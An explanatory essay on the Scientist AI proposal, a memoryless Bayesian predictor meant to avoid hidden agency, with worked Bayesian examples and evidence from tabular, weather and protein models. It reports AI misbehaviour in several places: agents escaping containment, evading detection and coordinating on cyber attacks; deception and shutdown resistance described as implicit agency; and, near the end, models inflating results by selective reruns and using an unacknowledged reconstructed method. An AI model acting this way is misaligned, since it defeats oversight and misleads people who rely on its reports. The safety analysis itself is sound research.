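# The cost of frozen weights and no persistent memory in AI for science

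## What is a memoryless scientific predictor, and why would anyone build one?

A memoryless scientific predictor is a neural network that takes a question about the world, along with some context, and returns only a probability. Its developers train it on a fixed body of evidence and then leave it unchanged until they train a new version. It keeps no record of the questions people ask it, so earlier questions don't affect later answers.

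The best-known design is the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed with twelve co-authors in February 2025. That June he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes three uses for it: helping human scientists, checking other AI systems' actions before they take effect, and assisting research on how to build more powerful AI safely. The first use is hard to reconcile with the design, because science advances by accumulating evidence, which a memoryless predictor does not do.

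Proponents accept that awkwardness because they worry about agents, AI systems that plan and act to reach goals. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, including cyber attacks. The Scientist AI is an attempt to keep the intelligence of such systems without their goals.

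### Weights, context and external stores

An AI system can keep information in three places. The first is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the statement that water boils at 100 °C at sea level appears often in the training data, the weights encode it, and the network gives it a high probability without further help. Weights are called frozen if they do not change between training runs.

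The context is whatever text accompanies a question. If a chemist asks for the boiling point of water and adds "the laboratory is in Denver, 1,600 metres up", the answer should be about 95 °C instead of 100 °C, but only for that query. The third place is an external store, such as a database, a folder of notes or a log of the laboratory's daily pressure readings. The store has no effect on the network until a person or a program copies some of it into a context.

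Persistent state is any information that survives from one query to a later one, such as a model's weights or an external store. A query's context counts only if something copies it into a later query.

### Prior, posterior and amortized inference

The theory behind the Scientist AI is Bayesian, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose that one compound in ten in a chemical library blocks a certain enzyme. Before any test, the probability that a given compound is a blocker is 10%, which is called the prior. A test comes back positive for 90% of blockers and 20% of other compounds, and this compound tests positive. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed result, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "blocker" and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "not a blocker", and then rescales the two to sum to one. The updated probability that the compound is a blocker, called the posterior,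 is 0.09 / 0.27, or one third. A second, independent positive test would raise it to about 69%.

In the Scientist AI, the competing hypotheses are whole theories of cause and effect, and the prior favours short ones. Each additional bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. To answer a question, the ideal reasoner averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Averaging matters for safety because, if two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the average still shows a substantial risk. A system that had settled on the other theory would show none.

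Nobody can compute that average exactly. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the example of wet grass. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained. Estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet is harder, because it means summing over snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other cause that the question leaves out. In amortized inference, developers train a network once on a great many simulated cases, and it then quickly returns an approximate posterior for each new question. The quality of that approximation is limited by the quality of the training.

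### How the Scientist AI fits together

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest account of the design, which it divides into three stages.

In the first stage, a program rewrites raw sources as statements that are either true or false, and separates what people measured or proved from what they only said. If a web page claims that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s², the dataset records as fact that a flat-earth society made this claim in 2025. The claim itself becomes a hypothesis for the predictor to evaluate. The aim is for the network to explain human text, including human scheming, without learning to imitate it. The finished dataset of n observations is called D_n.

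In the second stage developers train the predictor, Q. A query is a pair: a statement y whose truth is in question, and a context x. The network's output Q(y | x) should come as close as possible to the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior. The network can return its estimate directly. It can also draw on a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, much as a proof sketch bears on a conjecture. Q then assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over several such sets.

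The third stage puts ordinary, inspectable code around the network. This scaffold sends queries, runs tools and selects which answers to release. Its guardrail withholds an answer if, by the predictor's own estimate, releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above what they would be if the system released nothing. Any choosing and acting the system needs happens in the scaffold, where people can audit it.

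Training must be consequence-invariant throughout, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what its answers cause in the world. Developers would break this rule if they released two versions to hospitals and kept one because it led to better patient outcomes. They would also break it by choosing between versions based on the errors each made after release. They may still teach the predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own published answers. The rule is a main premise of a theorem in which Bengio and colleagues bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

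### Why an agent would need memory

All this is meant to prevent hidden agency, which is goal-directed behaviour inside a trained network that its designers did not specify and may not see. The formal 2026 paper calls it implicit agency and traces it to two ordinary steps in training today's language models. Learning to imitate human writing may bring human drives with it, and rewarding answers that people approve of selects for answers that influence people. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, describes flattery as a mild result and deception or resistance to shutdown as severe ones.

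In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), intelligence, and goal-directedness, and they hold that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. They define goal-directedness as a preference between outcomes that are otherwise equal. A chess program has such a preference because it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained in the standard way to give accurate probabilities has none, but it acquires one if its developers count one class twice as heavily as another.

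Such a preference is arbitrary, in that its opposite was just as possible. An agent therefore cannot infer it from evidence about the world and has to store it somewhere to keep pursuing it. Long plans also require memory. A system that gives a misleading answer on Monday in order to exploit it on Friday needs some trace of what it did on Monday. An agent's stored state may also include beliefs about its surroundings and itself, and the authors expect these to add up to situational awareness, a working sense of its own place in the world.

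The argument leaves open where the agent's goal is stored. If training put a preference into the weights, it would be present at every query, even if memory between queries were banned. The rule on consequences in training is meant largely to address this case.

### What "stateless" means

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal describes the requirement informally: each call to the system is a "fresh instance", and two calls with identical inputs return identical results. Any internal mechanism the network uses to read a long input piece by piece starts from scratch with every query. Feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query would undo this protection, because the system could then update its knowledge from call to call, as an agent does. The proposal is to avoid this, at least when the system is meant to be a pure predictor.

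The 2026 paper defines a predictor as a stateless function that assigns to every query in a fixed family a number strictly between 0 and 1, written to a set precision. It uses "stateless" to mean that the output depends only on the current query and that the predictor has no writable memory that persists from one evaluation to the next.

The definition limits the length of queries in the family, which limits how much new evidence a single query can contain. It also applies only to the predictor, so a memoryless predictor can be part of a system that has memory. Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail's context to include a history of past queries, which the scaffold would have to store.

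The two papers differ slightly on repeatability. The 2026 definition allows the output to be an average over randomly sampled explanations, so two identical queries could return slightly different numbers unless the random draws are also fixed. The predictor would still be stateless, because neither answer would affect the other, but repeating a query is not a perfect test for hidden memory.

### The difficulty for science

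Suppose D_n contains the general facts about the library and the first positive test for the compound that may block an enzyme, so a well-trained predictor gives a probability of about one third that it does. A laboratory then runs the second test, which is also positive. The evidence now supports a probability of 69%, but the predictor hasn't changed. A chemist who includes the new result in the context should get a higher probability, but another chemist who asks an hour later without including it will get about one third again.

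The alternative is to add Tuesday's result to the dataset and train again. The 2026 paper states that observations made after training, including observations of the effects of the predictor's own answers, do not feed back into the training run that produced the predictor. They may enter training only as ordinary records in a larger dataset, D_n', for a later run. New evidence can therefore reach the predictor only through the query or the next training run.

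For a single test result this is a small nuisance. But the 2025 paper on the Scientist AI describes research with the system as a repeating cycle in which it weighs theories against the data, proposes experiments that would best tell the theories apart, and receives new observations that enlarge the dataset. Each cycle produces evidence that the current version lacks, so the predictor that proposes the next experiment is out of date unless somebody has used one of the two routes.

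The Scientist AI has both restrictions, but either can exist without the other. Many commercial chatbots have frozen weights between releases but still have memory of their users, because software saves notes and inserts them into later conversations. A developer could also update a network's weights every night using the day's laboratory results, yet have it answer each daytime query with no record of the previous one.

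The two restrictions also have different drawbacks. If the predictor has no memory between queries, someone has to supply the relevant evidence with every query, and the system loses whatever it worked out along the way, such as a long chain of reasoning about one protein. This mostly means repeated computation and longer queries, and ordinary code outside the predictor can take over much of the bookkeeping. The drawback of frozen weights is harder to work around, because the network has to interpret every new result with concepts it formed from D_n. If a new instrument or class of material has appeared since then, a paragraph of context may not make up for thousands of examples the network never trained on.

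The two restrictions also protect against different things. Statelessness is meant to obstruct strategies that run across many queries. Fixing the dataset for each run keeps the results of the predictor's own answers from becoming a reward. Relaxing one restriction, for example with nightly retraining or a shared notebook, need not weaken the other, so it makes sense to assess the drawbacks of each separately.

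### What exists so far

The Scientist AI is a research programme, and nobody has yet released a working version. LawZero's research overview describes it as something the organisation is building towards and lists papers. One reports an experiment in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. That result bears on whether a model can notice that it is in training, but it does not test the Scientist AI design.

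LawZero has raised money faster than it has produced models. According to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, it reportedly began with US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. In November, an enthusiastic article in the Canadian publication Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

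The formal paper specifies what the data-preparation step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and its accuracy claims hold in the limit of large data and computing power. Whether the network keeps "someone said x" apart from "x is true" has yet to be tested. The authors also noted in 2025 that the amortized methods they rely on had so far handled only theories that were in narrow domains and short enough for networks much smaller than those of the leading AI systems.

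The name Scientist AI covers two plans. The short-term plan adapts an existing language model as a guardrail. The long-term plan trains a predictor from scratch, because a model pretrained to imitate people might have hidden agency. The 2026 safety argument concerns this second kind of predictor, so the first products could differ a good deal from the system in the theory. No full Scientist AI exists to experiment on, so any estimate of what it would lose by having frozen weights and no memory has to come from Bayesian theory and from measurements on other networks.

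## What would a perfect Bayesian reasoner lose if its weights never changed?

A perfect Bayesian reasoner would lose nothing, as long as every query included the relevant evidence gathered since training. Conditioning on evidence in stages gives the same posterior as conditioning on all of it at once, so the reasoner could keep its summary of the old data and condition on the new data. Real networks only approximate such a reasoner, and most of the loss from frozen weights comes from that approximation.

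### Updating in stages

Suppose a laboratory has produced some new records, E, since developers trained a predictor on D_n. If they retrain it on D_n', which adds E to D_n, the target is P_0(y | x, D_n, E). If they put E in the query's context instead, the right answer is P_n(y | x, E), the old posterior conditioned further on E. The two are equal:

P_n'(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n, E) = P_n(y | x, E).

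This holds because the last expression is the ratio P_n(y, x, E) / P_n(x, E). Since P_n is the prior conditioned on D_n, the numerator equals P_0(y, x, E, D_n) / P_0(D_n) and the denominator equals P_0(x, E, D_n) / P_0(D_n). P_0(D_n) cancels, which leaves the definition of the middle expression. The argument assumes only that P_0(x, E, D_n) is above zero. The new records may depend on the old ones, look nothing like them, and arrive in any order.

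In the enzyme example, taking the two positive tests one at a time gave 69%. Using both tests at once gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for "blocker" and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 for "not a blocker". The probability of "blocker" is then 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.036), which is again 69%.

### What a stale answer costs

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a new synthesis succeeds. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under that prior, after S successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (S + 1) / (n + 2). If 12 of the first 20 trials succeed, the prediction is 13/22, or 0.591. If 32 of the next 40 succeed, the total is 44 of 60 and the prediction rises to 45/62, or 0.726.

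Here too, updating in stages gives the same posterior as updating on all the data at once. Starting from a uniform prior, 12 successes in 20 trials give a posterior density for the success rate θ proportional to θ^12 (1 − θ)^8. The next 40 trials, with 32 successes, multiply it by θ^32 (1 − θ)^8. The product, θ^44 (1 − θ)^16, is the same as the result of updating the uniform prior on all 60 trials together.

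A common way to score such predictions is by their logarithms. If a forecast gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, its loss is −ln q, so certainty in the right outcome loses nothing and a 50% forecast loses 0.69. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The cost of a wrong probability is its average loss minus the average loss of a forecaster who knows the true rate, a difference known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true success rate is 0.75, a forecast of 0.591 costs

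0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.591) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.409) ≈ 0.056 nats per prediction.

| Where the evidence is | Predicted success rate | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trials in the weights, the other 40 left out | 0.591 | 0.056 nats |
| 20 trials in the weights, 40 in the query | 0.726 | 0.0015 nats |
| All 60 trials in the weights after retraining | 0.726 | 0.0015 nats |

A loss of 0.056 nats per trial adds up to 5.6 nats over 100 trials, so a forecaster who knew the true rate would typically have given the actual run of results a probability about 260 times higher than the frozen forecast did. For the updated forecast, the factor is about 1.2.

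The example makes updating look more useful than it usually is, because the first 20 trials happened to go badly. Averaged over the samples a laboratory might draw, estimating a rate from n trials adds roughly 1/(2n) nats of log loss per prediction, or about 0.025 after 20 trials and 0.008 after 60. After 2,000 trials the added loss is 0.00025, and another 40 trials would barely change it. Failing to update therefore hurts predictions most on questions with little evidence so far, which are often the ones researchers are working on.

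### "It is true" and "it got recorded"

The argument above treats E as the same condition whether it enters through training or through a query. In the formal design of Bengio and colleagues, the two conditions differ slightly. Each observation has a selection variable, X_i, which identifies the statement that became the i-th record. Training on a record therefore conditions on the statement being true and on its having been selected, while a query's context conditions only on the statement being true. The ordinary query language cannot refer to selection variables, although Bengio and colleagues note that they could extend it.

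For a single new record e, the two routes lead to

- retraining: P_0(y | x, D_n, e is true, X_{n+1} = e)
- query: P_0(y | x, D_n, e is true)

These agree if, given everything else in the conditions, e was equally likely to be recorded whether or not y is true, but they differ if the recording process favours certain results.

Suppose a laboratory tries a new procedure ten times, and its log contains only the entry "trial 3 succeeded". A chemist who copies the entry into a query gets a predicted success rate of 2/3, which is correct for one success in one trial under a uniform prior. But suppose the laboratory always logs one randomly chosen success from each run of ten, and logs nothing if all ten fail. Then the entry shows only that at least one of the ten trials succeeded, and that is likely under almost any success rate. The correct prediction for an eleventh trial is 0.54, barely above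 the prior prediction of 0.5.

Scientists know this problem as publication bias. A retrained predictor could correct for it if its data showed how the laboratory chooses what to log. A frozen predictor could also correct for it if the query were worded "this laboratory logs one success per run, and it logged trial 3" instead of "trial 3 succeeded". The design already distinguishes what someone reported from what is true, so the scaffold could word queries this way. But someone would have to know how the laboratory chose which results to log and include that in every query.

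### Networks that learn from their context

Researchers have trained networks to do this kind of updating with their weights frozen. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prior-data fitted network, a version of the transformer architecture that language models use. To train one, developers write a program that samples random tasks from a prior. For each task, such as an unknown curve, the program generates a small dataset and hides one of the values. The network receives the rest of the dataset and gives a probability distribution for the hidden value. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct value. The tasks are new each time, so memorising a particular dataset doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to get from a dataset to a prediction.

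Müller and colleagues proved that the average loss is lowest when the network's predictions match the exact Bayesian ones. After training, the weights stay fixed. A user puts a real dataset in the context and gets a prediction in one pass through the network.

The weights of such a network hold only the prior, and all the data are in the context. In the Scientist AI, the weights would also reflect D_n, but P_n then serves as the prior for any later data. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the predictor matches P_n on every query in its family. That includes queries whose contexts describe experiments nobody has done yet, so perfect training would also teach the predictor how to update.

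Müller and colleagues tested the network on Gaussian processes, a standard Bayesian model of smooth curves, and its predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On a harder version with no exact solution, the network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximation methods and was at least 200 times faster.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested a close version of the success-rate example. They trained one small transformer on flips of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and another on flips of coins whose bias was always 0.2 or 0.8. Both matched the exact Bayesian predictions at every bias and sequence length tested. Knowing that 0.2 and 0.8 are the only possible biases should save a perfect reasoner 2.290 bits over 256 predictions on such coins, and it saved the second network 2.293 bits.

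Harder problems needed larger networks. In one, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently, and the network had to infer the pairing again in every sequence. Two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian calculation that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training came within about 0.002 bits of the ideal.

The most developed networks of this kind are the TabPFN family, which predict missing values in tables. The first TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows of data. The version described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025) handled up to 10,000, and *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit to a million. TabPFN-3 was trained entirely on synthetic data, and on TabArena, a standard benchmark, a single pass beat every other model, including models tuned to each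 dataset.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the report on the company's September release, ranks the new model family first on all seven benchmarks it covers, including first of 89 methods on TabArena. Google's competing TabFM also makes predictions from a table in its context (Google Research, *Introducing TabFM*). So these networks can learn a great deal from new data even though their weights are frozen. However, a table is tidy evidence, with its columns already chosen and labelled.

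### Where real networks fall short

Queries have a maximum length, so the new evidence may not fit. In the success-rate example, two counts can replace the 40 individual results, because under the model nothing else about the trials matters. Outside such simple models, people have to guess what to keep. If the synthesis fails on humid days, a summary that omits the weather leaves out the information needed to discover this. Longer queries are also slower. Above about 128,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5's computing time grows with the square of the number of rows.

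Another loss is the amortization gap, which arises because one network has to handle every case. A dedicated calculation could search for the best available approximation to the exact posterior for a given context, while the network has to produce one immediately. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) defines the gap as the network's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior minus that of the dedicated calculation. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), an early study of networks that model images, found that the gap accounted for nearly half of the inference error on handwritten digits and considerably more than half on colour photographs, and that larger networks reduced it.

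For modern prior-data fitted networks, the gap appears to be small. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) compared one with a slow, high-quality reference calculation, which performed only slightly better. They also trained several copies of a network that differed only in their random seeds and synthetic data. The copies kept disagreeing as the networks and the amount of training data grew, especially in situations that were rare in training. Averaging the copies improved predictions. However, disagreement between copies would not reveal an error they all share.

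More evidence doesn't always close the gap either. Young studied neural processes, related networks that compress their context into a fixed-size summary. In an exact Gaussian process, the uncertainty at a point depends on where the measurements were taken, not on the values measured. Young's networks estimate it from a summary that mixes locations with values, and part of the error this causes remains no matter how many measurements arrive. Young's remedy is to change the architecture to predict uncertainty from the locations alone.

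*Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) shows that for some models, no network of any size can close the gap. In one of its experiments on a series of observations, a small network that saw the current and previous observations could close the gap, but a fairly large network that saw only the current one couldn't. This is a reason to worry more about what the scaffold leaves out of a frozen predictor's query than about the size of the network.

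A trained network also doesn't automatically give the same answer when it receives data in stages as when it receives it all at once. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) designed a network that, at prediction time, produces the same approximate posterior whether it receives the data in batches or all together. This is no longer guaranteed if the part that reads the data uses attention, the mechanism that lets transformers relate one record to another.

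TabPFN has no such guarantee. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) tests how consistently models revise their predictions when a new block of data arrives. A score of zero means perfect consistency. Exact Bayesian models scored within 0.0005 of zero on every dataset, while TabPFN's network scored about 0.1. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) finds a related inconsistency between such models' predictions for different columns. Language models need separate tests, which a later section covers.

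Networks also have trouble with contexts unlike those in training. Hülskamp and colleagues found that the gap was largest at whichever dataset sizes had been rare in training. According to *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer given more data than it ever saw in training behaves like a Bayesian who gives each observation the wrong weight. At half weight, for example, 44 successes in 60 trials would count as 22 in 30. The predicted success rate would hardly change, from 0.726 to 0.719, but the network's uncertainty about it would be much too high.

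The accuracy argument for the Scientist AI has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the predictor gets close to P_n on nearly all the queries it will receive in use. They acknowledge that it could still be overconfident on rare queries, and a report of an experiment unlike any before it is likely to be one.

A missing hypothesis is the hardest shortfall to fix from outside the network. If a prior gives a theory zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise that probability. Bengio and colleagues avoid this in theory by giving every causal model in a very broad class some prior probability and assuming that at least one of them is correct. A finite network has no such guarantee, because it may never have learned to represent the theory that the new evidence supports.

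Feder and Urbanke's experiments show how large this loss can be. They trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol encoded a pair of independently changing values, then scrambled the symbols so that the values the network read off were no longer independent. They had calculated beforehand that, in one version of the test, an exact Bayesian with the training prior would keep losing about 2.24 bits per prediction, however long the sequence became. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian was losing 2.30 bits and the network 2.31. The network was doing nearly perfect Bayesian updating over the wrong set of theories, so a longer context could not have helped it, though training on scrambled sequences might have.

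It is unclear how often this happens with real data. Hülskamp and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured this part of the error for prior-data fitted networks. The TabPFN-3.5 report gives some indirect evidence from BeyondArena, a benchmark of messier datasets. Conventional neural networks tuned to each dataset still do better there than TabPFN-3.5 when the task is to predict for a group absent from the data, such as a new hospital, or for a later period. They also do better on very large tables, and many of the time-ordered datasets are large, so the effects of size and time are hard to separate. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on both kinds of task when datasets have at most 100,000 rows.

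## How far behind do real frozen predictors fall?

Weather forecasting gives more direct evidence than tables do of how a network with frozen weights performs as the years pass. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run such a network in daily service since February 2025, and its weights stay fixed for months while new observations arrive every few hours. On ordinary weather, networks like this lose little accuracy even when their training data are several years old. They do worse when the form of their input changes.

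### Old weights, fresh weather

An AI weather model typically takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, the current one and one from six hours earlier, and predicts the next six hours ahead. Software feeds each prediction back into the model until the forecast covers ten or fifteen days. A conventional physics-based model assembles the starting snapshot, which meteorologists call the analysis, from a wide range of observations. The AI model's weights store how weather behaves in general, and the snapshots supply today's weather as context. A single snapshot in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, contains about 236 million numbers.

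Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, tested how a weather model's forecasts worsen as its training data gets older. They trained four copies of the model on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, and had each copy forecast the weather of 2021. Copies with more recent data generally did better. But even the copy with no data from the three years before 2021 was competitive with HRES, then ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast, at predicting the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather. On other variables it tended to beat HRES, even though ECMWF upgrades HRES once or twice a year.

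The missing years probably mattered more because they were recent than because they added data. Three more years add less than 8% to a 39-year record, and *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that starting the training data in 1993 instead of 1979 made a negligible difference to a version of ECMWF's model. Lam and colleagues suspect that recent data let the network correct for recent biases in the weather, but they say the cause is not fully understood.

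*UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025), from the University of Texas at Austin, ran GraphCast over the decades since 1979 and found no significant trend in its two-day error on the same measure from 1980 to 2023. Most of those years were in the training data, so this is weak evidence about unseen weather. The paper also found that versions trained through 2020 did better in recent years than versions frozen in 2017.

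Hurricanes are a harder test, because each season brings only a few dozen storms. Google DeepMind trained a separate version of its WeatherNext Cyclones model for each season from 2023 to 2025, using data through the previous year, according to Hugging Face's *weathernext cyclones* page. Every storm in those tests was therefore new to the network. Even so, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain equal to roughly a decade of progress in meteorology. The 2025 version ran during that season, when the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica.

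Recent input data is valuable enough that developers have worked to supply it faster. ECMWF produces its analysis every six hours, and the latest one is always between 6 and 12 hours old. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that also takes hourly satellite images, which are at least five hours more recent than the analysis, and issues a new forecast every hour. The hourly updates improve short-range forecasts, especially for rain. The weights stay fixed from hour to hour, though the developers first had to train the network to read satellite images.

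Even with fresh input, the same model's temperature forecasts were strongly biased in places with few weather stations, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. The developers greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour to the training data, at random locations, with values interpolated from the analyses.

### When the measurements change

According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), ECMWF first trained its own network, AIFS, on a consistent reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2022. It then fine-tuned the network, meaning that it continued training from the existing weights, on the analyses it had used for live forecasts from 2016 to 2022. The whole process took about three days on a supercomputer. The version in service until May 2026 therefore had no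 training data from the three years before that date.

The main problems with AIFS came from periodic upgrades to ECMWF's physics-based model, which produces the analysis. Each upgrade, known as a cycle, slightly changes the numbers that describe the same atmosphere. The first operational version of AIFS took soil moisture as an input, which the previous version had not. Some time after its launch, it began to forecast blobs of rain far from any weather system, a fault ECMWF staff called "rain pox". Slides from ECMWF (2026) list a change in soil moisture values from a new cycle among the causes. In August 2025 ECMWF released a new version to correct a fault in the rain forecasts.

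A bigger change came with Cycle 50r1, which ECMWF introduced on 12 May 2026. It coupled the ocean and atmosphere more strongly and represented sea ice differently. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that when the existing AIFS was given the new analysis, its errors in air temperature at two metres rose by up to 20%. The atmosphere was behaving as before, and the new analysis was meant to describe it better, but the network had learned to forecast from the old one. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), on a related model for longer-range forecasts, says that fine-tuning also ties a model's skill to the source of its starting data.

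ECMWF had five months of prototype data from the new cycle to adapt the network. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using the data. A final round of training on the prototype data alone either overfitted or failed to learn the new analysis, depending on the size of the training steps. Mixing the prototype data with older operational data worked better. The resulting version, AIFS v2, went live on the same day as the new cycle. With the new analysis as input, it outperformed the old version.

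Retraining did not recover everything. Over the Arctic, the new version's temperature errors were up to 30% larger than the old version's were with the old analysis. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the test compared each version with its own analysis, and the losses are less evident against observations. Clare and colleagues call the remaining effect small and attribute it to limited training data for winter sea ice. Google also retrained its model. The production version of WeatherNext 3 has training data up to 30 June 2026, and Rasp and colleagues added experimental data from the new cycle going back to January.

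### Proteins: fixed weights and a growing library

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has another way to take in new evidence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold's software first searches databases for chains related to the new one, mostly from other species, and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Positions that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so the alignment contains clues to the shape. The network's weights stay fixed, but each newly sequenced organism adds to the databases and can improve a prediction without retraining.

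How much this helps depends on how many relatives the search finds. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the AlphaFold 2 paper, reports that accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and that going beyond about 100 brings only small gains. It suggests this is because the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape, but not to refine it.

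Results from CASP15, a blind competition in structure prediction, show that the search stops helping for chains that belong to a larger assembly. *Improving AlphaFold2-based protein tertiary structure prediction with MULTICOM in CASP15* reports the correlation between the accuracy of AlphaFold 2's predictions and the logarithm of the effective number of sequences in the alignment. The correlation was 0.84 for single-chain proteins and about zero for chains in an assembly. Contacts with other chains help shape a protein in an assembly, and a longer list of the protein's own relatives doesn't contain information about those contacts.

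Gains also depend on the kind of molecule. *Limits of deep-learning-based RNA prediction methods* gave several networks the same RNA alignments. Deeper alignments were associated with better predictions for every method, especially AlphaFold 3 and NuFold, but large gains came mainly for molecules with very many known relatives.

Other researchers have tried to improve the search. In 2021, AlphaFold 2's database had confident predictions for only about 70% of human proteins. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* describes a method that searches much larger collections, including metagenomic data, which come from sequencing all the genetic material in an environmental sample. Its developers chose 5,042 of the 6,757 human proteins without a confident prediction to retry.

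The search is less useful when a protein binds a small molecule, which is what most drugs are. AlphaFold 3 and its competitors predict the protein and the small molecule, or ligand, together. A common test is Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 high-resolution protein-ligand structures. *Pearl* (2025), a paper from the developers of the Pearl model, reports that the model placed the ligand accurately and in a physically plausible way in 85.2% of cases, against 74.4% for AlphaFold 3.

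Averages like these include many structures that resemble the training data. The benchmark therefore includes measures of how similar each case is to the training set, including the similarity of the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemistry. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) uses the group with 0–20% similarity as its "challenging subset", and only 83 systems in that group had predictions from all four models it compared. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) found that these newer models generally beat older methods but still have trouble when the ligand binds in a way unlike the known examples. A likely reason is that a molecule invented by chemists has no evolutionary relatives, so a sequence search gives no information about the ligand itself, and the network has to rely on what its weights encode about similar molecules.

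Truly new test cases are hard to find. *BioEmu2* (2026) explains that the developers of another model removed 584 systems from Runs N' Poses because laboratories had deposited those structures by 30 September 2021, even though the database published them later. Users of a frozen model may still get some warning when its predictions are unreliable. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) finds, from sets of 25 predictions for each case in the benchmark, that predictions are more likely to be accurate when they agree with each other.

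### Can a language model rediscover a method it never saw?

Research in general is harder to measure than forecasting or structure prediction. The closest test so far comes from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from its scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the usual approach learns only from a single number per attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program, to teach the model why the attempt failed.

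Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither model had the SDPO paper in its training data. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it made training much slower, and correcting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

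Epoch AI then tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. They did better but still fell short of SDPO. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO that was not acknowledged in its write-up. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

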